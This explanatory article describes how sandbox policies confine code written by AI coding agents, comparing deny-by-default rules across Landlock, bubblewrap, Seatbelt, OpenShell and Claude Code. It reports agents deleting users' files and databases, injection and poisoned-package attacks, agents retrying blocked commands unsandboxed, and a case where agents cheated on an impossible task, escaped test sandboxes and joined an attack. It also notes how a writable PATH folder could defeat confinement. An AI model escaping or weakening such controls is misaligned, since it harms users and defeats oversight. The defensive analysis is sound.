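# Deny-by-default and per-binary policies for sandboxing code written by AI agents

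## Why code written by an agent is confined, and the terms needed to follow how

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model do software work on a computer. The model edits files, installs packages, runs tests and uses the results to choose its next step. Most of what runs during this work is agent-generated code: commands, scripts and programs that the model writes or picks, usually without a person reading them first. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what such code can reach, according to a set of rules called a policy. A deny-by-default policy refuses every request that no rule allows. Most agent sandboxes apply their rules to a running program and everything it starts. A per-binary policy applies some of its rules to particular program files, so it can let git contact a code host while blocking a test script from doing so.

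### What a coding agent does on a machine

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in six products, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The user opens a session in a project directory and types a task. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command". The harness executes it and returns the output, and the model chooses the next call. A session can run to hundreds of rounds. Some tools are built into the harness and do one narrow job each, but the shell tool accepts any command line, so the agent can use it to start any program the user could.

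A binary is an executable file on disk, such as `/usr/bin/git`, and a process is a running program. A process can create another process, called its child, which normally then loads a different binary, a step called exec. A process and all its descendants form a process tree. For example, when the agent runs the test suite, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python starts whatever programs the tests need. To use the disk or the network, a process must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. It does this by making system calls, such as those to open a file, connect to an address, or start a binary. The system described in *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks the security-relevant calls before the kernel acts on them, and it made about 28,000 decisions in an average bug-fixing run.

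Every process also runs under a user account. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel's ordinary permission check compares that account with the file's owner and permissions, regardless of which program the process is running. An agent that a developer starts runs under the developer's account, and so does code from a package the agent has just installed. Both can therefore read anything the developer can, including every other project on the machine and the developer's SSH key (the file that proves the developer's identity to other servers).

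### An honest user and untrusted code

Joos and Pradel assume that the user sets a legitimate task, the harness works as its vendor intended, and the kernel and system tools are sound. They distrust the model's judgement and most of what it encounters during the task. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, goes further and treats the agent itself as the adversary, whatever made it hostile. This second approach is the practical one for writing a policy, because a request to delete a file reaches the kernel in the same form whether it comes from a mistake or an attack.

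Most publicly recorded incidents of harm by agents are accidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 72 incidents in which an agent did real harm, and 62 of them had no attacker. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 290 reports of agents misusing files and listed a wrong action by the model as a cause in 130. Some of these errors are tiny. Willison (2025) reproduced a command that should have deleted three project folders but ended with a stray `~/`, the shell's shorthand for the user's home directory, and so deleted that as well. Other errors occur because the agent misunderstands its environment. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which relays a developer's own account, Claude Code was told to work on a copy and leave the originals alone. The copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals, and while cleaning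 up the agent followed them and deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes.

Prompt injection is the best-studied attack. A model receives the user's request and the contents of files and web pages as text, with no reliable separation between instructions and material to work on. An attacker can plant instructions in something the agent will read, such as a bug report or a web page, and the model may carry them out. Wang and colleagues classed 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products as prompt injection, but only 2 of the 72 incidents with real harm. That gap probably overstates how rare the attack is in practice, because a copied key often goes unnoticed, unlike a deleted database. Models have also become harder to fool this way. The same team rebuilt twelve published injection exploits and tested five models from four companies on them. Harm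 followed in 2 of 180 sessions, though in about a third of the logged sessions the planted text never reached the model.

Malicious tools and packages did much worse damage in those experiments, with between 49% and 73% of sessions ending in harm, depending on the model. In these attacks, the model has no suspicious instruction to resist. Joos and Pradel give the example of an add-on tool that checks whether a code change is well formed, as advertised, and then silently deletes a system file that holds password data. A poisoned dependency works in a similar way. Projects rely on packages that strangers maintain, and installing a package or running tests that import it can execute its code. An attacker who has compromised the package only needs the agent to do its normal work. Attackers can also publish malware under package names that models tend to invent, a risk that Prasakis lists.

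### Why limits on the process beat checks on the command

Harness makers began by checking the text of each command. A filter compares the command line with a list of patterns, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in Codex and 122 in Microsoft's VS Code Copilot, with each set running to thousands of lines of code. Even filters this large fail, because many different commands can have the same effect. For example, a rule against the delete command `rm` does not stop a Python script from removing the same file.

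The reverse problem is worse for agents. One harmless-looking command can have almost any effect, because the effect depends on files that the command only names or loads. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the script contains. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent builds a project with the routine command `cargo build`, and a build script in one dependency reads the user's SSH key and alters the shell's start-up file. Neither act is visible in the command, so a person asked to approve it, who sees the same text as the filter, is no better able to detect them. Joos and Pradel found that a second model that reads the agent's whole transcript does not do much better against test attacks that included malicious tools and booby-trapped test suites.

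But any program must make a system call to read the key, however the command was worded, so a limit at that level blocks the read itself. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as restrictions on the environment that bind any process in it, including child processes. When a restriction blocks an action, the agent sees an ordinary error, such as a failure to write a file.

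The kernel can't always distinguish downloading a package from uploading a stolen file, because both can appear to it as an encrypted connection to a numeric address. Many sandboxes therefore send traffic through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that can check which site a connection is for.

### The features that do the enforcing

Six names recur in agent sandboxes:

- Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets any process restrict its own access to files and some other resources, even without administrator rights, as Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains.
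- seccomp, also part of the Linux kernel, filters the system calls a process may make.
- Linux namespaces give a process its own view of the machine, for instance a file tree or a network with most of the real one missing.
- bubblewrap is a small Linux program that starts another program inside such namespaces.
- Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS, whose kernel enforces a written profile of permitted operations.
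- eBPF runs small verified programs inside the Linux kernel, where they can observe operations and, at the kernel's security checkpoints, refuse them.

Unlike using Landlock, loading an eBPF program that refuses operations generally requires administrator rights. For this reason, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, built their sandbox for developers' machines from Landlock and seccomp.

Products combine these features. As of July 2026, *Harness Engineering* (2026) lists bubblewrap for Codex on Linux, with Landlock as an older fallback, and Seatbelt on macOS. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt, but only if the user switches the sandbox on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must limit both files and the network. Code with open network access can send out any key it can read, and blocking the network isn't enough if the code can tamper with files to escape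 the sandbox and regain access. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited them largely through his own contacts, so the figure is only a rough signal.

### A bug fix in a Python project

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a Python project. The code sits in `/home/user/project`, with a shared copy on GitHub. The agent fetches the latest version with git, installs the project's dependencies with pip (Python's package installer) into a folder inside the project, edits the source and runs the test suite. Between steps, the harness calls the company that hosts the model. In a typical set-up, the work needs roughly this:

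| Step | Files | Network | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the model | Read the agent's settings and access key; write a session log | The model provider, throughout the task | The harness |
| Fetch with git | Read git's settings in the home directory; read and write the repository | GitHub, with a credential if the code is private | git and its helper programs |
| Install with pip | Read the dependency list; write the package folder, a cache and temporary files | The Python package index and its download server | Python; for some packages, a build script and a compiler |
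| Edit the source | Read and write the project | None | The harness or small shell tools |
| Run the tests | Read the project, its packages and system libraries; write temporary files | None, unless a test needs a service | Python and whatever the tests start |

Programs also open files that nobody would think to list. Joos and Pradel found that directory-listing commands open `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts, to turn user numbers into names. When the sandbox blocked this, the commands printed the numbers and kept running. Such surprises seem manageable for common tools. Wang and Zheng ran Python and the test runner pytest unmodified after giving them access to their temporary directories.

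The harder problem is that the rows need different access. The tests need no network, while pip cannot work without it. Wang and Zheng make the same point about JavaScript projects, where the installer needs the network and write access to the package folder, but the tests that follow should have neither. A single fixed policy for the whole task has to allow everything that any row needs. A poisoned package that activates during the tests can then reach GitHub, the package index and any credential that git can read. Some designs keep the credential outside the sandbox. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic gives git a limited substitute credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, including which branch it would change, before attaching the real credential.

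### What a policy leaves open

All of these features except full virtual machines rely on the kernel that the untrusted code calls. If that kernel has an exploitable flaw, the code may get past every rule. For this reason, Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and recommend a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, when mutually hostile users share a computer. Prasakis builds on microVMs but leaves open whether they are always safer than a Seatbelt policy, because that depends on the attacker.

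A more common limit is that a policy cannot prevent harm done through access it rightly grants. An agent allowed to edit a project can also ruin it, and Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents discarding work that the user had not yet saved to git. Data can also leak through a site that the policy permits.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts three deletions of live databases that show the limits of confinement. At the company PocketOS, the agent found an overly powerful access token in an unrelated file, and a policy that listed only the files the task needed might well have hidden it. At DataTalks.Club, the agent was migrating infrastructure when it relied on an out-of-date record and ran a command that destroys infrastructure. The job required that kind of access, so a file or network rule could hardly have blocked the mistake without also blocking the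 work. In the third case, the coding service Replit's agent deleted a customer's database during a declared freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues rebuilt that incident with a test suite that shared its database with the live site. In about half the sessions, the agents wiped the live records, mostly by running the tests to check a fix.

Sandboxing can also fail to prevent delayed harm. The agent's finished code usually leaves the sandbox, and a harmful line in it may do nothing until a build server or a colleague runs it under looser rules.

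Sometimes these kinds of weakness combine. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on security tasks in sandboxes that were meant to be isolated. Wang and colleagues report that agents given an impossible task looked for a way to cheat through an internal package repository, the sort of service that pip needs, and noticed agents in other sandboxes there. About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. To get out, the agents also used a chain of software vulnerabilities that they had found themselves.

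## What "deny by default" means, and when a policy only appears to have it

Under a deny-by-default policy, the sandbox allows a request if and only if at least one allow rule matches it and no overriding deny rule does. Write A for the set of allow rules, D for the set of deny rules and r for a request:

`allow(r) = (some rule in A matches r) and (no rule in D matches r)`

The rules in A form the allowlist. A denylist policy drops the first condition, so it allows anything that no rule in D matches. Both kinds can contain deny rules, and they differ only on requests that no rule matches. With no rules, an allowlist policy refuses everything and a denylist policy allows everything.

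Suppose the policy for the agent fixing a bug in `/home/user/project` allows writes inside that folder but forbids changes to `.git/hooks`, where git keeps scripts that it runs automatically. A write to the developer's desktop matches neither rule, so the sandbox refuses it. A denylist with only the hooks rule would allow it.

### The argument from 1975

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the idea in 1975 under the name "fail-safe defaults", as one of eight design principles for protecting information in computers. They credited it to Edward Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They were concerned with shared machines, where the system had to keep one user out of another's files. They left out safeguards against a user's own mistakes, reasoning that a user can bypass those at will. An agent sandbox has to cover both cases, because the code may be hostile or just wrong.

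Applied to agents, the argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can list every harmful action in advance.
2. Somebody can list the actions that the work needs.
3. People notice a wrong refusal, but they tend not to notice a wrong permission.

If all three premises hold, only the allowlist can be completed, and people will notice its mistakes without having to look for them. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the first and third premises more or less directly, but mostly took the second for granted. Under another of their principles, least privilege, each program should run with only the access its job requires, which assumes that somebody knows what the job requires.

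The first premise holds for files and network hosts. When a developer installs a new cloud tool, it creates a new credential file, which a denylist written last month won't include. An attacker can register a new domain whenever a defender blocks the old one.

System calls are different, because the kernel has a finite number of them and people have studied which are dangerous. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, uses a denylist for them. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists 21 system calls that the sandbox always blocks while agent code runs, and a few that it blocks under certain conditions. The seccomp filter in Sandlock, as Wang and Zheng describe it, also denies a chosen set of calls and allows most others. This approach is probably sensible, since ordinary programs need many calls and the list of dangerous ones is short.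 Its weakness is that it allows a call added in a later kernel until someone adds that call to the denylist.

The second premise is the weakest. A person could write down most of what the bug fix needs beforehand, in a table of five rows, but could not do the same for a task such as "find out why the build is slow". Wang and Zheng describe agent behaviour as "generated, not known in advance", but someone has to fix a static policy before the agent has decided what to run. The right decision can also depend on details that no list could contain, such as the arguments of a command the model has just composed.

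Some sandboxes let the policy change during a run. Sandlock lets the program that hosts the agent watch system calls and tighten the rules, for instance by cutting off the network once the test runner starts. The starting policy must still be broad enough for everything that happens before then. OpenShell and Claude Code can also loosen the policy. They block an unlisted host and ask a person whether to add it to the allowlist. The allowlist then records what somebody approved, which may be quite different from what the work needed.

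The third premise has two parts. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a faulty mechanism for granting permission will tend to refuse too much, and that somebody will quickly complain. The second part is less certain with an agent, because the model encounters the refusal first and may carry on with a worse result. The directory listings that Joos and Pradel observed, for example, showed numbers instead of names. The model may also try to leave the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code as of May 2026, the harness prompts the model to analyse a failure that the sandbox caused. The model may then ask to run the same command unsandboxed, which normally requires the user's permission. This can happen just as easily whether the refusal was correct or mistaken. The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting can disable these unsandboxed retries.

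The other half of the premise, that wrong permissions go unnoticed, holds up well. NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal policy and reading the log of denied requests to find out which hosts are missing. An unnecessary rule never appears in that log because it doesn't cause any denials, so a policy maintained this way becomes more permissive over time unless somebody also looks for rules to remove.

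The case for deny by default is strongest where a task needs access to only a few things that rarely change, such as the folders a bug fix writes to and the hosts it contacts. It is weaker for reads, because even common tools open unexpected files. Some products roughly follow this division, denying writes and network access by default but allowing reads.

### A separate default for each kind of access

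"Deny by default" describes one kind of request at a time. In Claude Code's sandbox, as of May 2026, the defaults for shell commands are these:

- **Writes:** refused outside the working directory and its subfolders.
- **Reads:** allowed across the whole computer, except in certain denied directories.
- **Network:** refused until the user approves the domain.

Writes and network access are denied by default, but reads are allowed unless a denylist blocks them. If a poisoned package runs during the tests, it can't alter the shell's start-up file, but it may well be able to read the developer's SSH key and every other project on the machine unless the settings deny those paths. The network rule then has to stop the package from sending that data elsewhere, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out.

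A user can tighten the reads. Anthropic's own example denies the entire home directory and then allows the current project again:

`"denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."]`

This denies reads in the home directory by default, while files elsewhere on the computer stay readable. The agent's git would then need an extra entry for its settings file, which is also in the home directory. The example works only because `allowRead` takes precedence over `denyRead`. For network domains, an entry in `deniedDomains` takes precedence over a broader entry in `allowedDomains`, so a reader has to know the order for each kind of access.

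The two lines must also be in the project's settings file, not the user's personal settings, where the dot refers to Claude Code's own configuration folder and the project stays blocked. At least this mistake fits the third premise, since the first command that tries to read the source code fails.

Some actions fall outside these defaults. Claude Code sandboxes shell commands and the processes they start, but its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Users can also exempt commands by pattern. Anthropic suggests exempting Docker, a program for running software in containers, because it doesn't work inside the sandbox. If a project's tests need a database in a Docker container, the Docker commands that manage it then run without the sandbox's limits.

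OpenShell denies more by default. It gives the agent's code read access to system directories such as `/usr` and `/etc`, and write access to the working directory and `/tmp`. Any other path needs an entry in the policy. The proxy refuses every network connection unless a rule matches the host, the port and the program making the request. Once it allows a connection, however, it lets the program send that host anything unless the rule also specifies what kind of requests to inspect.

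A missing list can also turn deny by default into allow by default. Companies can manage GitHub's Copilot agents through a settings file, which can include an allowlist of MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools). According to GitHub's reference for these settings, Copilot blocks any server that doesn't match the allowlist, but if the allowlist is left out, it allows every server that isn't on a separate denylist. An empty allowlist should therefore block every server, but an administrator who deletes the last entry and then removes the empty key could end up allowing every server that isn't on the denylist.

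### Rules that match everything and rules that only log

If an allow rule matches every request, then every request meets the first condition in the definition, and only the deny rules have any effect. The policy is then a denylist, even though the software's default has not changed.

In OpenShell, each network rule names the programs that may use it, and these names can be patterns. NVIDIA warns that the pattern `/**`, which matches every program on the disk, defeats the purpose of naming programs, although the rule still restricts the host and port. OpenShell automatically rejects a few overly broad policies, such as one that makes the root directory `/` writable. An automatic check can easily flag `/`, but whether `/home/user` is too broad depends on what the developer keeps there.

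A rule can even inspect every request without blocking any. A sample policy in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets one program, `curl`, contact one web service. It turns on request inspection and sets it to "enforce", but it also sets the access level to "full", which permits every type of request. The inspection therefore has nothing to block, although the rule still restricts which program can connect and where.

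In audit mode, the sandbox records violations of a rule but lets them through. OpenShell uses this mode by default for rules about individual web requests, though it still blocks connections to unlisted hosts. If a developer gives the agent read-only access to GitHub's API and a test script sends a request to delete a branch, the proxy logs a violation and forwards the request. It returns an error only if the policy also contains `enforcement: enforce`. Someone reviewing the file could easily see "read-only" and not notice that this setting is missing.

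NVIDIA recommends audit mode as a first stage, to find out whether the rules fit the real traffic before they can break anything. It is one of the few easy ways to test the second premise on an actual project. But a team may never move on to the next stage, because everything appears to work.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered recording break-ins instead of preventing them. They noted that a record can help when the owner can then make the stolen information worthless, but that a clever attacker may erase the record. OpenShell's proxy runs outside the sandbox, which should make its log harder to tamper with. The log's usefulness still depends on what the developer can fix afterwards. A developer who learns of a stolen key can replace it, but the log won't restore a deleted branch.

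### Settings that combine

A sandbox's policy often comes from several files, such as one from the company, one from the developer, and one from the project. Even if each file is strict on its own, the resulting policy depends on how the product combines them.

Claude Code merges the lists of paths from every settings file. In Anthropic's example, the company's settings allow writes to `/opt/company-tools` and a user adds `~/.kube`, the folder for a tool that manages clusters of servers, so the sandbox allows both. The final A contains every allow rule from every file, so an additional file's allow list can widen access but not narrow it, and an administrator can't assume the company's list is complete. Deny lists merge as well, so the administrator can forbid particular writes, but that means going back to listing what is harmful. For reads, even a deny rule may not hold, because a user's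 `allowRead` entry can override the company's `denyRead`. Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code ignore all `allowRead` entries except the company's, and another that blocks all network domains outside the company's list.

Copilot's sandbox works more like a minimum standard. A project's settings request a policy, and the company's settings can make the result stricter (GitHub, 2026). OpenShell uses a third method, in which an administrator can set a global policy that replaces the policy of every sandbox. OpenShell then rejects changes to individual sandboxes until the global policy is removed.

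These methods produce different results in the bug-fix example. Suppose the company's policy allows writes only in the project folder and `/tmp`, and the developer adds pip's cache, which is normally elsewhere in the home directory. If the product merges the lists, pip can write to its cache. If the stricter policy applies, the sandbox blocks the write and pip has to work without the cache. Under a global policy, the developer can't add the cache.

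A central settings file can also leave gaps. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) states that the company's file takes precedence over users' own files for the settings it supports, but every setting in it is optional, so the file doesn't control any setting the administrator leaves out. Copilot refreshes the file only hourly or when a user logs in, so a stricter rule may not reach a running agent immediately. Since August, GitHub (2026) has also let companies mark particular settings that individual teams may override.

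Policies also grow during use. When Claude Code prompts the user about a new domain, the user can allow it once or permanently. An endpoint approved in OpenShell stays in that sandbox's policy across restarts, until someone destroys the sandbox. After a few weeks, the policy in force may be much broader than the file the team reviewed.

### When the sandbox cannot enforce its policy

All of this assumes that the operating system enforces the policy, which it may not do if a component is missing or the kernel is too old. In that case, software that fails closed refuses to run or denies the request, while software that fails open continues without the protection.

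This can happen on an ordinary machine. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap, which users often have to install themselves. Ubuntu 24.04 and later versions also stop bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception. The products differ in how they respond:

| Product | Problem | Default response | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (May 2026) | A required component is missing, or the platform is unsupported | Shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed | `failIfUnavailable` stops it from running |
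| Copilot app | The system cannot enforce the requested policy | The sandboxed shell fails with an error | None needed |
| OpenShell, basic file protection | Landlock is missing or older than the version in Linux 6.2 | Refuses to start | None needed |
| OpenShell, the user's own file rules | Part of the policy cannot be applied | `best_effort` may skip that part and raises a high-severity alert | `hard_requirement` refuses to start |
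| Sandlock | Landlock is missing or older than the version in Linux 6.12 | Refuses to run | None needed |

By default, Claude Code shows a warning and keeps working if its sandbox is unavailable. That is tolerable when a developer is there to read the warning, but it gives no protection in an unattended run. Anthropic intends the `failIfUnavailable` setting for organisations that require the sandbox as a security measure, and anyone who leaves an agent running overnight arguably has the same need. The Copilot app fails closed, but its sandbox is off by default, so this helps only people who have switched the sandbox on.

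OpenShell's `best_effort` setting is harder to judge, because the effect depends on what it skips. If the policy allows access to a folder that doesn't exist, skipping that entry removes a permission and does no harm, but skipping the entire set of rules removes the restrictions too. According to NVIDIA's documentation in May, OpenShell checked its built-in list of folders for missing ones before applying it. Without that check, a single missing folder could have made the whole Landlock policy fail and left the sandbox with no file restrictions. The allowlist would then have failed by allowing everything, which is the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder expected. Their argument covers mistakes in the list, but this list would never have taken effect. The newer documentation describes a mandatory layer of file protection beneath the user's rules, and OpenShell won't start without that layer.

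The minimum kernel versions reflect what older versions of Landlock couldn't block. Before Linux 6.2, Landlock couldn't control truncation (cutting a file short or emptying it), so a rule against writing to a file didn't fully protect its contents. Sandlock requires a later kernel, which also lets Landlock control network ports and some of the ways processes communicate. On Linux 6.8, OpenShell's basic protection would work, but Sandlock wouldn't start. Not starting is safer only if the developer doesn't then run the agent without a sandbox.

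Sandlock applies the same principle to individual requests. It denies any operation it can't check reliably, for example because the program could change the details after the check but before the operation runs.

Some of these gaps are easy to check for. Sandlock has a command that reports which protections the kernel supports, and OpenShell has one that shows the settings in force and where the policy came from. A more direct test, run inside the sandbox before the agent starts work, is to try a harmless action that the policy should forbid, such as creating an empty file outside the project. If the file appears, the policy, the merged settings or the enforcement isn't working as intended.

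## How file and process rules are written

A policy file lists the folders that agent-generated code may use, but Landlock, bubblewrap and Seatbelt can't all express the same rules. For example, bubblewrap can easily make a project writable while keeping one folder inside it read-only, but this is awkward to do with Landlock.

### A Landlock ruleset, step by step

With Landlock, a process restricts itself. In an agent sandbox, a trusted launcher usually does this and then loads the shell or the agent, so the limits are in place before any untrusted code runs. The kernel documentation by Salaün gives these steps:

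1. The launcher creates a ruleset and declares which kinds of access it will control, such as reading, writing or deleting files.
2. It adds exceptions. To let programs run, for instance, it opens `/usr` and adds a rule that allows reading and executing everything beneath it.
3. It sets a flag, `no_new_privs`, so that neither it nor its children can gain privileges by starting a special program such as `sudo`.
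4. It locks the ruleset with a final system call. Nothing can remove the restrictions after that, although the process can add more. Every process it starts from then on inherits them.

Landlock denies by default only the kinds of access declared in step 1. If the launcher declares writing but not deleting, the agent's code can delete any file that the developer could. Salaün explains that this keeps a kernel update from breaking programs. If Landlock automatically denied every kind of access it could control, an update that added a new kind would make existing sandboxes stricter. The drawback is that somebody has to keep the declared list up to date.

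A process can stack up to 16 rulesets. One matching rule is enough for a ruleset to allow access, but every ruleset and the kernel's ordinary permission check must allow it. Adding a ruleset can therefore only narrow access, unlike adding a settings file in Claude Code, which can widen it.

This helps with the bug fix, because the tests need less access than the steps before them. The launcher can start the test runner with a second ruleset that allows writes only in the temporary directory, so a compromised package whose malicious code runs during the tests can't alter the source code. pytest may warn that it can't save its cache in the project, but the tests still run. The second ruleset must apply only to the test process, because the agent's shell could never remove it and the agent still has code to edit.

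Landlock rules only grant access, so they can't exclude part of a folder. A rule that makes the project writable also makes `.git/hooks` writable. The launcher could instead grant write access to each of the other subfolders, but then the agent couldn't create a new file at the top of the project. Salaün recommends attaching rules to the most specific folders possible, which works only if the project keeps sensitive files out of the folders the agent needs to write to.

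The kernel checks permission to read or write when a process opens a file, not at each later read or write. A file that the launcher opened before locking the ruleset stays usable, so the launcher has to close any files the agent shouldn't inherit.

### What later versions of Landlock added

Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13 and could initially control only files. By June 2026 its interface had reached version 10:

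| Version | What a ruleset can control from this version on |
|---|---|
| 2 | Moving or linking files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | Truncation |
| 4 | The TCP ports on which a program may listen or connect |
| 5 | Special commands to devices |
| 6 | Signals to processes outside the sandbox, and connections to them through one type of Unix socket |
| 8 | All threads of a process at once, instead of only the thread that locks the ruleset |
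| 9 | Connections through Unix sockets that have a path on disk |
| 10 | UDP ports |

Version 7 added control over logging. Truncation needed a separate access right because a program can empty a file while opening it only for reading. Salaün recommends always granting or refusing the write and truncation rights together.

Sandboxed code can use signals and sockets to affect programs outside the sandbox. A signal can stop another process. Without Landlock version 6 or some other barrier, agent-generated code running under the developer's account could shut down the developer's editor. A Unix socket connects programs on the same machine, and some powerful services accept connections through one. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the whole host. Before version 9, Landlock couldn't block that connection, even if the policy made the folder containing the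 socket inaccessible.

Landlock's network rules are much cruder than its file rules. They can specify only a port number, and almost every website uses port 443, so a rule can't allow GitHub while blocking an attacker's site on the same port.

Salaün advises programs to check which version the kernel supports and drop any features the kernel lacks. This is sensible for adding some extra protection to an ordinary application. There is more reason for a sandbox to fail closed when nobody has read the code it runs.

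### Hiding files with bubblewrap and describing them to Seatbelt

bubblewrap builds a new file tree for the process. The launcher chooses which directories to mount, meaning which ones will appear in the tree, and whether each is read-only. A file that it leaves out doesn't exist inside the sandbox. If a test script looks for the developer's SSH key, it gets "no such file" instead of "permission denied". The model might draw the wrong conclusion from this, for instance that the developer never created a key.

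Mounts can also nest, so the launcher can mount the project as writable and then mount its `.git` folder read-only on top, an exception that Landlock doesn't support.

bubblewrap only hides what the launcher leaves out, and coding agents often leave out very little. On Linux, Codex mounts the whole disk read-only and then the project as writable, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, an article on an unofficial blog about the product. The developer's other projects are then safe from changes but still readable.

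Salaün argues that namespaces, which bubblewrap relies on, were not designed for access control and that their complexity can cause security problems, especially when untrusted code can manipulate them. He wrote Landlock, so he may be biased, but others act on the same concern. OpenShell stops sandboxed code from creating new user namespaces, and recent versions of Ubuntu restrict them by default. Docker containers may also block the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. Claude Code has a mode for this case, but Anthropic says that it considerably weakens the sandbox and should be used only where something else provides the isolation.

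A virtual machine can hide files in the same way. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes in which the agent runs on a Mac as usual but sends its commands to a separate Linux system. That system contains only the folders that the user mounts, each either read-only or writable. Because the agent runs outside that system, its commands can't modify the agent. But the commands run on Linux, so Python packages compiled for macOS won't work there.

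Seatbelt leaves the file tree as it is and checks each operation against a written profile. A much simplified profile for the bug fix might look like this (on a Mac, home directories are under `/Users`):

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-fork)
(allow process-exec)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/user/project"))
```

The second line denies everything that no later line allows. The next two lines let processes start other programs, and the last two allow reads everywhere and writes in the project. A working profile needs more entries, such as those allowing access to the system services that common programs contact. A profile can also deny access to a folder inside an allowed one. Because a profile is text, the harness can generate a new one whenever the policy changes.

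### The guarantee as a formula

Whichever mechanism enforces it, a file policy aims at a guarantee of this form:

`writes(P) ⊆ W`

`reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R`

P is a process in the sandbox, and both lines must hold for P and all its descendants. `writes(P)` is the set of files that P creates, changes or deletes, and `reads(P)` is the set of files whose contents it reads. W, the workspace, is the set of all files under the folders that the policy makes writable, and R is the set of all files under its read-only folders. ⊆ means "is contained in", and W ∪ R is the set of files in W, R or both. Together, the two lines mean that the process tree changes files only in the workspace and reads files only in the workspace and the read-only folders.

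The second line protects more when R is smaller, and it rules out nothing when R is the whole disk. The defaults in Claude Code and Codex are close to the whole disk, so the first line provides nearly all the protection.

The guarantee also covers only P and its descendants. A sandboxed process can have a service outside that tree write a file without violating either line. This can happen with Docker and with WSL2, the Linux environment built into Windows. When a Linux command in WSL2 starts a Windows program, WSL2 passes the request to Windows over a Unix socket, and the new program would run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks that socket, so the command fails.

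A process can also get secrets without reading a file. Developers often keep access keys in environment variables, which a process normally inherits from the program that started it, so a sandbox that limits only files would pass them on. *Running Codex Safely* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex scrubs these variables before the agent starts.

### A file policy for the bug fix

In the format that OpenShell uses, a file and process policy for the running example could look like this:

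```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /dev/urandom, /home/user/.gitconfig]
  read_write: [/home/user/project, /tmp, /dev/null]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
  run_as_group: sandbox
```

Each entry has a reason:

- `/usr` and `/lib` hold Python, git and the libraries they load. They are read-only because code that could change them could replace the programs themselves.
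- `/etc` holds system settings, including the list of accounts and often the certificates that identify trusted websites. NVIDIA warns that write access to system folders would let the agent change which certificates the system trusts.
- `/dev/urandom` supplies random numbers, and `/dev/null` discards whatever a program writes to it. Many ordinary programs and scripts fail without them.
- `/home/user/.gitconfig` contains git's settings. It is read-only because those settings can name programs for git to run.
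- `/home/user/project` is where the agent edits the source and pip installs the packages.
- `/tmp` is for the temporary files of pip and the tests. OpenShell's sandbox has its own `/tmp`, but a sandbox that shares the developer's real one should use a fresh subfolder, because other programs leave files there.

Neither list includes the rest of the home directory, so the SSH key, the shell's start-up file and the other projects are out of reach even though no rule names them. If the harness runs inside the sandbox too, it needs another writable folder for its session log and read access to its settings.

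Because of `hard_requirement`, the sandbox won't start for a developer who has never created a `.gitconfig`. The last two lines set the account that runs the agent. This account also needs ordinary permission to write to the project folder, because Landlock can't grant access that the kernel's usual check refuses.

OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox. Network rules can change while the sandbox is running, but to add a folder, the developer has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. This fits how Landlock works, since a process can't loosen a ruleset after applying it.

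### Writable folders that hold programs

The formula limits what the sandboxed process writes, but a program outside the sandbox may later run what it wrote. Anthropic warns in particular about write access to folders on the shell's search path, system configuration folders and the shell's start-up files. The search path, PATH, is the list of folders where the shell looks for a program when someone types its name. If agent-generated code can write to one of these folders, it can plant or replace a program that the developer will later run with full access. Commands it adds to a start-up file run with the same access the next time the developer opens a terminal.

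People can easily grant this access by accident. When pip installs packages for one user instead of one project, it puts their commands in a folder under the home directory that is often on PATH. If pip fails in the sandbox, someone may make that folder writable to fix the problem. Installing the packages into the project avoids the need to do this.

A writable PATH folder could weaken the sandbox itself. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex on Linux uses the first copy of bubblewrap it finds on PATH. If sandboxed code could put its own version in a folder that comes earlier on PATH, the next session might start without real confinement.

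Codex keeps three folders read-only inside an otherwise writable project: `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. A script planted in `.git/hooks` could run when the developer next makes a commit. The other two folders hold files that configure agents, and write access to them could let the agent change the conditions of its next session.

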